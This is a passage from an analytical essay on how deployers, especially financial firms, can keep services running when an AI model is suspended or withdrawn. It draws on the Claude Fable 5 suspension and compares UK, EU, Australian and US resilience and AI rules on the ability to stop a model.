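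At the launch, Anthropic said that Fable 5's lead over its other models grew with the length and complexity of the task. Switching to an older model might therefore make no difference to short questions but ruin a long analysis. The switch can also be easy to miss. Fable 5's safeguards already passed some requests to Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that evaluators running one test of long tasks found this happening partway through, with only a separate log entry to mark it. A deployer should record which model produced each answer, or it may partly test a different model without realizing it.

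Security settings can get lost in the same way. Mesaglio and colleagues pointed out that companies might have changed their own controls when they upgraded to Fable 5, and that going back meant restoring the old ones. They also told security teams to watch for scams that promised renewed access.

#### Why the case says little about deep dependence

Fable 5 had been available for three days when it was suspended. The research firm Forrester judged that most businesses had not yet meaningfully built it into their products and services, and that the suspension was unlikely to have had a substantial effect on them (*Total Recall*). Three days is too short for staff to forget how to work without a model, or for managers to dismantle the department it replaced. Most users only had to switch back to the model they had used the week before, which was still running.

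The case shows that a widely available model can disappear within hours, on a Friday night, for reasons unrelated to the customer or its contract, and with no known return date. It is poor evidence that a deployer could cope with losing a model it has used for two years. The Pentagon's much slower removal of Claude is a better guide to that.

The suspension of Fable 5 also differs from a withdrawal for misbehaviour. Customers had no particular reason to distrust Opus 4.8 or to recheck the answers Fable 5 had already given them, whereas the insurer in the fifth scenario would have reason to do both. The advice that followed the suspension is still sound in either case. IANS's *Fable and Mythos Return, Industry Questions Remain* (2026) recommends adding model suspensions to continuity exercises, and Forrester recommends testing fallback models in advance and listing every workflow whose code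 names a specific model.

### How tests mislead

Advance warning makes almost every test result look better than it would in a real withdrawal. If staff know that the model will be switched off on Tuesday, they will reset their passwords, postpone their leave and clear the queue on Monday. The 18-hour delay in the insurer's test would probably disappear, although on the planned staffing figures a delay that long shortens the time the insurer can last by more than four days. Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug* (2026) suggests asking what would happen if a model were withdrawn with 48 hours' notice or less, and Fable 5's customers had no notice. The insurer could announce only the month of the test and give the exact date only to the few people who can call it off.

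Organisers prefer quiet periods because they are safer, but a quiet day may test nothing. When only 3,000 claims arrive, the rules might sort about 825 and 78 people can triage up to 2,340 more, so the queue never grows. To recreate the pressure of January, the insurer could use only 58 of the 78 people. It would still need to add the unusual claims that a winter storm brings, taken from old files. It would also learn little from a single day about the third week, when people are tired and their usual work has been piling up.

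Many plans assume that the spare model works. In a discussion exercise, someone says that the service will switch to the spare, and nobody questions it. On 17 June 2026, five days after Fable 5 disappeared, most of the leading models in Copilot became unavailable for about 70 minutes. GitHub's *Incident with Copilot Availability* (2026) attributes the outage to an invalid configuration change. Some programmers who had just replaced Fable 5 with another model may have lost that one too, though the fault came at an off-peak hour and a few models kept working. A spare that handles 200 of the insurer's claims a day may also hit a usage limit at 4,000. The insurer should therefore run the spare at full volume at least once, and the organiser should sometimes announce halfway through an exercise that it has failed.

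Finally, many tests end too early, when the model comes back. After a 19-day withdrawal, the insurer still needs almost two weeks to clear the backlog. Some problems appear only during that period, such as claims that both a person and the model have triaged, or reserve staff who left on the first morning because everyone thought the incident was over.

The restored model may differ slightly from the one that was withdrawn. Fable 5 returned with a stricter safety filter, which Anthropic acknowledged would flag more harmless requests during routine programming. A full exercise should therefore test the returned model before it gets any live work. The exercise should end only when the queue is back to normal and the manual records match the computer's.

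## Whether resilience rules make shutdown realistic

The triage insurer's test showed that its plan falls about ten days short. Closing that gap will cost money, which the insurer is more likely to spend if the law requires a working plan. Resilience rules require a service to continue when something it depends on fails, while AI rules require people to be able to stop a dangerous system. A deployer that depends on a model needs to be able to do both, but many deployers are subject to only one set of rules or to neither.

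### Duties to keep the service going

UK financial firms have to stay within their impact tolerances even if another company supplies the model. The PRA holds a firm responsible when a supplier's failure causes an important service to exceed its limit. If the developer withdraws the triage model on a Friday night, the insurer is accountable to its regulators for the resulting queue, whatever the contract says about the developer's liability.

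The Bank of England takes a similar approach to payment systems. In its June 2026 statement, the Bank accepts that an operator may not always be able to meet its tolerance. The operator must then bring the service back within tolerance, explain what went wrong, and give that service priority when deciding what to improve.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to financial firms since January 2025, goes into more detail about leaving a supplier. As Shelby points out, an AI system that supports a financial service counts as information and communication technology (ICT) under the Act, so the full framework applies to it. Article 28 requires a firm to have an exit strategy for any ICT service it buys from outside to support a critical or important function. The firm must be able to leave without disrupting its business, breaching other rules or harming the service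 its clients receive. It has to identify alternatives, plan how to move the work and the data, and test the plan. The article lists deteriorating quality among the risks to prepare for, which fits a model whose performance is declining.

Article 30 of DORA requires contracts for these functions to include a transition period, during which the supplier keeps providing the service while the customer moves. This helps when a developer retires a model, but is little help when the model misbehaves, because the developer would be continuing a service the firm no longer trusts. For example, an insurer that needed 29 days to replace a model giving wrong answers would have a contractual right to keep using that model in the meantime.

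Australia's CPS 230 standard comes closest to the insurer's calculations. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) brought it into force in July 2025 for banks, insurers and pension funds. For each critical operation, a firm must set the longest disruption it would tolerate, the most data it would accept losing, and the minimum level of service it would maintain while working by other means. UK firms only have to consider adding a minimum service level.

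An Australian version of the triage insurer could set its limit at five days with at least 45% of busy-season volume. It would have to treat claims processing as critical unless it could justify not doing so, and notify APRA within 24 hours of a disruption exceeding its tolerance. APRA can also order a firm to change its tolerance, so the insurer could not simply choose a generous one.

### Whether regulators oversee AI developers

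A deployer alone can't make a large developer more reliable. The UK's critical third parties regime gives regulators some direct authority over suppliers that many financial firms depend on. The Treasury designates the companies covered, generally on the regulators' recommendation, according to the Bank of England's *Critical Third Parties (CTPs)*. A designated company must manage the risks to its systemic services and keep regulators and customers informed, particularly during major incidents. The regulators' November 2024 rules also require it to set its own maximum tolerable disruption for those services and to prepare for their orderly termination.

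Those last two duties would help anyone who depends on a model, but no specialist AI developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, had been designated by mid-November 2026. The first four companies designated were Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle (FCA, *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*, 2026). On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, 2026).

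Amazon, Google and Microsoft also develop AI models, but the Treasury says oversight covers only specific systemic services. So the designation of Google's cloud business doesn't show that regulators oversee Gemini, even when banks use it through that cloud.

Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system* (2026) predicts further designations of critical third parties on a rolling basis, though the government has said the total should stay small. Designation takes around six months, according to Linklaters' *UK lays out six-month process to choose critical third parties*. If regulators had recommended an AI developer at the start of December 2026, it would probably have been designated around June 2027.

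EU supervisors have a similar list under DORA. The first version, in November 2025, contained 19 companies, including the large cloud providers but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. Clancy and Pielichata (2026) report in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that the list covers some EU subsidiaries, but that regulators' control over cloud providers could still be limited.

The insurer would still need its own fallback even if the Treasury designated the triage model's developer as a critical third party. Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the Critical Third Parties regime* (2026) warns firms not to treat designation as a substitute for testing their response to disruption or checking their exit arrangements.

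### Duties to be able to stop

The EU AI Act's strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness, price life and health insurance, or prioritise emergency calls. Article 14 requires the developer, which the Act calls the provider, to build these systems so that a person can disregard or reverse their output and halt them with a stop button or similar procedure.

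Article 26 requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A deployer must suspend use and inform the developer and the authorities if it has reason to think that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when used according to its instructions. Under Article 20, a developer that has reason to think its system breaches the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate.

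Deployers were due to take on these duties in August 2026. Shelby reports that a provisional agreement of 7 May 2026 postponed them to December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The agreement still needed formal adoption when Shelby wrote in July. The duties would probably not apply to the triage insurer's model anyway, because the Act's high-risk list does not include sorting home insurance claims.

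The best-known equivalent in the United States, the *AI Risk Management Framework* from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is voluntary. Under its provision Manage 2.4, organisations should have mechanisms to supersede, disengage or deactivate an AI system whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with its intended use, and should assign responsibility for using them. NIST's 2024 supplement on generative AI suggests a communication plan for such a deactivation, covering the reasons, workarounds and alternative processes.

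| Rules | Who follows them | Main duty if a model has to go | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK operational resilience | UK financial firms | Keep important services within tolerance | In force |
| DORA | EU financial firms | Leave the supplier without harming clients | In force |
| CPS 230 | Australian banks, insurers and pension funds | Maintain a minimum level of service | In force |
| UK critical third parties | Nine designated suppliers | Manage risks to systemic services | In force |
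| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Developers and deployers of listed systems | Be able to halt the system, and suspend it if it presents a risk | December 2027 or August 2028 under the provisional agreement |
| NIST framework | Organisations that choose to | Assign responsibility for deactivation | Voluntary |

### Two families of rules

Shelby divides these rules into two families. AI rules focus on the model and help a firm decide whether a system is fit to rely on. They count harm, bias and a lack of transparency as failures. Resilience rules concern whether the service survives when the system is unfit to rely on or absent, and they count unavailability and intolerable disruption as failures.

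A firm can therefore comply fully with one family of rules and remain exposed to the risks the other covers. Suppose a bank's credit-scoring model is accurate, fair and well documented, and a trained employee can halt it at any moment. If the bank has dismissed everyone who used to assess loans, halting the model would also halt lending. Conversely, a bank with 200 experienced loan officers in reserve might keep using a biased model for a year because its resilience staff checked only whether the model was running.

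The two families of rules also treat suppliers differently. Shelby writes that firms complying with AI rules mainly want documents and proof of compliance from a supplier, whereas resilience rules make them consider whether they could replace it. A supplier could pass the AI compliance review with excellent documents and still be the only company whose model works with the firm's software.

The division is useful, but the two sets of rules overlap. Article 15 of the AI Act mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to make a high-risk system robust, and the NIST framework recommends contingency processes for failures in high-risk third-party AI. On the resilience side, the PRA does not count a service as within tolerance if it continues without sufficient integrity. The clearest difference is that the AI rules set no limit on how long users may go without the service, so a deployer could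 meet the AI Act's duty to suspend a system and still leave its customers waiting for months.

Shelby recommends one register for both families, so that the people who check a model for drift share their findings with the people who keep the service running. European banks will need something like this anyway. Once the high-risk duties apply, a bank that finds its credit-scoring model presents a risk will have to suspend the model under the AI Act, while DORA requires it to keep any critical lending service running. DORA already applies, so the bank can't wait until 2027 to prepare a fallback.

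### How the rules help

The rules assign responsibility before anything goes wrong. If a UK firm has a chief operations officer, the PRA expects that person to be responsible overall for carrying out its resilience policies, and allows no more than three people to share the role. The board must approve the list of important services, the tolerances and the written self-assessment. David Geale, an FCA executive, told a parliamentary inquiry that senior managers should show that they understand and control the risks in their areas, and that AI did not need a new senior role (Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026)).

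Requiring a named executive to explain any shortfall to the board helps with a withdrawal because it gives at least one person a reason to fix the problem. Otherwise, nobody has much reason to take responsibility for the fallback. The team that runs the triage model wants the model to succeed, and the managers who lend their staff for training lose working days.

The duty to test has a similar effect. The insurer could have run its exercise without any law requiring it, but a test that takes people away from paying work is easy to put off. The PRA also expects a firm to record the scenarios in which it would exceed its tolerance, so a bad result should reach the board.

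No regulator pays for the fallback, but the PRA tells boards to use tolerances when they decide where to invest. This can lead firms to spend on the fallback before a shutdown, when it is cheap. Once the model is off, both the reserve staff and the people who could train them are busy with the queue of work.

Some evidence suggests that firms have taken the message seriously. The FCA's 2026 review was broadly positive about progress, according to Pinsent Masons' *FCA's operational resilience findings necessitate action on contracts* (2026). In the 2026 survey of AI in UK finance, 40% of respondents said information security and operational resilience were a major constraint on adopting third-party AI, the most common answer (Wraight). A firm that hesitates for this reason may avoid becoming dependent on third-party AI. But nobody has compared similar firms with and without these rules, so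 the rules' effect is hard to separate from that of ordinary caution and the memory of recent outages.

### How well the objections hold up

The strongest rules cover few sectors. The UK rules on impact tolerances don't apply to a hospital that uses a model to read scans or a council that uses one to assess benefit claims, though either may harm people faster than an insurer would. The EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity is broader. It requires organisations in fields such as energy, transport and health to plan for business continuity, but not to set a maximum tolerable disruption for each service. The AI Act covers still more sectors, but it applies only to the uses it lists and doesn't require organisations to keep the service going.

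The reliance on self-assessment is also a weakness. Firms set their own tolerances, choose their own scenarios and write their own accounts of the results. Pinsent Masons notes that some less mature firms reported no vulnerabilities, which the FCA took as a sign that their tests may have been too mild. Weaker firms' documents also contained little or no evidence that risk, compliance or internal audit staff had contributed. Payment system operators only have to share their written assessments with the Bank of England if it asks for them.

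Regulators can still challenge an insurer's plan, and the UK rules are binding even though much of the detail is in guidance. Such challenges would be easier if the insurer had to report its planned staffing, its measured claims per person and the date of its last test. Without these figures, a supervisor can judge how clearly the insurer explains its plan but can't tell whether it would work.

The rules can apply to a permanent shutdown, despite the objection that regulators wrote them for outages that end. Much of their language does suit temporary outages, such as the references to recovery times and periods of unavailability. But the tolerance is a limit on disruption to the service, which can recover even if the model never returns. Nothing prevents a firm from testing a permanent loss, and DORA's exit strategies are explicitly for leaving a supplier. There is still a narrower gap, because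 exit plans generally assume that the old service stays usable during the move, while business continuity plans assume it will soon be back. A misbehaving model may be unusable during the move and may not return soon, so the deployer has to combine the two plans and run its fallback from the first hour until the replacement is ready.

In paragraph 4.2 of SS1/21, its statement on tolerances, the PRA accepts that "rapid technological change may be a reason" for a firm to miss its tolerance, since improvements can take time. AI models change every few months, so a firm could use this excuse almost continuously.

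The surrounding text limits the excuse of rapid change. In the same paragraph, the PRA rejects complicated business models and cross-border services as good reasons and treats them as vulnerabilities that the firm should address. An insurer that replaced the work of 134 people with a model chose to change how it does business, so its case looks more like these vulnerabilities. In the next paragraph, the PRA expects prompt action and a plan with suitable timing. The most sensible reading is that rapid change can excuse a delay in building the fallback but not the lack of a plan. The PRA could remove the doubt by confirming that a firm's own decision to adopt AI does not qualify as an excuse.

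The last objection is that a manager might use the tolerance to justify keeping a faulty model running. The PRA's guidance on suspending a service does not support this, and leaving the model on would not achieve compliance anyway, because a service whose results lack integrity is already outside its tolerance.

The danger comes from how firms measure compliance. The insurer would record six days without the model as a breach. But no rule requires it to set a numerical error level, so it might not record six days of misdirected claims unless it had added a correctness threshold to its tolerance.

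### The Treasury Committee and the regulators

On 20 January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee published its report on AI in financial services (UK Parliament's *AI in financial services* (2025)). The committee said that the Bank of England, the FCA and the Treasury were exposing the public and the financial system to potentially serious harm by waiting to see what happened (Lewis Silkin's *Treasury Select Committee says that current approach to AI in financial services* (2026)).

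*Financial overseers' approach to AI risks 'serious harm'*, in Financial Planning Today, reports two complaints from the committee that are relevant to shutdown. The Bank and the FCA did not run AI-specific stress tests, and the Treasury had not designated any critical third parties, although the regime was more than a year old. The committee wanted the tests to begin, and it wanted the major AI and cloud providers designated by the end of 2026.

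The authorities' replies came out together on 16 April, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026), the Bank's deputy governor, Breeden, rejected the phrase "wait and see". Breeden pointed to the Bank's supervision of firms' AI use, its surveys and roundtables, and a consortium studying dependence on a few model suppliers, and added that a supplier of AI services could be designated if its failure would endanger financial stability.

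The letter also reports that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee is monitoring four areas: AI in banks' and insurers' core decisions, AI in financial markets, operational risks from AI service providers, and AI's effect on cyberattacks. In April 2026 the committee judged that firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that threatened the financial system, but that the risks could grow rapidly. It asked the Bank and the FCA to do more work on AI agents in payments and markets.

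Breeden was right that the Bank had been active, but most of the work listed in the letter would not test the withdrawal of an AI system. The committee had asked for tests of market shocks driven by AI. The Bank replied that it was analysing scenarios for the economy and markets and working to include AI in cyber and operational tests. An industry taskforce the Bank supports had published two severe but plausible scenarios, both about attackers who use new AI technology. A bank could complete both and still not know whether it could operate without its own models.

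The same taskforce has published a model for dividing responsibility between AI suppliers and financial firms, as an agreed baseline for managing security risks. A deployer still needs to settle in its contract who must notice when a model's answers get worse.

In May 2026 the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury issued a joint statement on frontier AI (the most capable models). According to Shelby's summary, it warned that these models already exceed a skilled human's cyber abilities, and work faster, at lower cost and on a larger scale. The authorities urged firms to fix vulnerabilities, oversee their suppliers and improve their ability to recover, but introduced no new rules. The statement mainly concerns AI-enabled cyberattacks, although better recovery also helps a firm that has to switch off one of its own models.

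By mid-November the Treasury had met half of the committee's demand on designation, designating large cloud providers but no specialist AI developer. In the 2026 survey, 40% of firms rated critical third-party dependencies as a high or severe concern, and 63% expected to do so within one to three years (Wraight).

### Pressure to keep a model running

Resilience rules mostly bind the deployer, but other people may also want the model to stay on. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that people can have the technical ability to stop a system and still face strong pressure to keep it running. The paper is a conceptual study of catastrophic risk and does not measure that pressure. The point also applies on a much smaller scale, since the ability to stop a system is of little use to someone who can't accept the consequences of stopping it.

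A developer loses revenue when it withdraws a model from every customer, while much of the harm from leaving it on may fall on other people. Suppose a model earns €10 million a day and its developer has an annual turnover of €10 billion. Withdrawing the model for 19 days would cost up to €190 million, or less if customers moved to the developer's other models. Once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, failing to take corrective action could bring a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, here €300 million. On these figures alone, withdrawal would cost less than the expected fine only if the chance of the maximum fine were above about 63%. The risk of reputational damage and customer claims would give the developer more reason to withdraw the model, and it may also want to prevent harm.

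Customers' dependence adds to the pressure. Executives lobbied for the return of Claude Fable 5 even though most businesses had barely begun to use it. A model that had run hospitals' bookings and banks' fraud checks for two years would have many more defenders, and some would rightly warn that stopping it suddenly could hurt people.

Designating a developer as a critical third party could have a similar effect. The developer would have to keep disruption to its systemic services within a maximum tolerable level, and regulators would monitor it for outages. The duty to prepare for termination partly offsets this. Regulators could go further and require the developer to show how it would withdraw a model that many banks use.

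Governments are also customers, and the Pentagon allowed exemptions even while it was removing Claude. Financial regulators still rely on AI far less, but Breeden writes that the Bank of England has given staff off-the-shelf AI assistants and that the PRA is exploring language models for tasks such as extracting data. If supervisors came to depend on the same model as the firms they supervise, they would have their own reason to hope that a fault was minor.

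A good fallback weakens all these pressures because it makes stopping less disruptive. An insurer that can operate for weeks without its model has much less reason to ask the developer for a few more days of use than one whose service would fail within days. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise treat replacement options, and institutions that can revise an arrangement, as ways for people to keep meaningful control after delegating work to AI.

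### Governments' powers to block a model

The suspension of Fable 5 was the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier AI model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The law firm advised customers to record when they lost access and which substitute they used.

It also warned that a firm switching models still needs a compliance review. Customer contracts, data rules or the firm's own validation procedures might require approval first. A deployer that has not approved a backup model in advance could therefore spend the first days of a government suspension waiting for its lawyers to clear one.

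Proposals for new US powers include little on continuity of service. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill of September 2025, would bar developers from deploying advanced systems unless they took part in a federal testing programme, with penalties of at least $1 million a day. The bill addresses the dangers of the model but contains no duty to keep customers' services running. That omission matters more for a model that thousands of businesses have already built into their work than for one that nobody uses yet.

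California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, briefly addressed the problem. It would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down fully and, when doing so, to take into account, as appropriate, the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, such as hospitals and power companies. But the bill set no minimum service level, notice period or duty to provide a fallback. A developer reluctant to shut down a model could also have cited the infrastructure clause as a reason to wait.

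The EU's DORA is a more developed example. As a last resort, national authorities can order a financial firm to suspend its use of a service from a designated supplier until the supplier has dealt with the risks that regulators identified. Article 42 requires the authorities to consider the danger to the firm's continuity before they do this, and to give the firm enough time to carry out its exit strategy. The power covers only designated suppliers, so it does not apply directly to OpenAI or Anthropic. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The Commission may hold a structured dialogue with the developer first, but it has no equivalent duty to give deployers time to switch.

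US legislators could copy DORA's approach and require a transition period whenever the danger allows one. If a model is leaking data or attacking other systems, the authorities would have to act at once, and a guaranteed notice period would prolong the harm. They could exempt essential services, but those services would then continue to run on the dangerous model. In an emergency, deployers have to keep services running with fallbacks they prepared before the order arrived.
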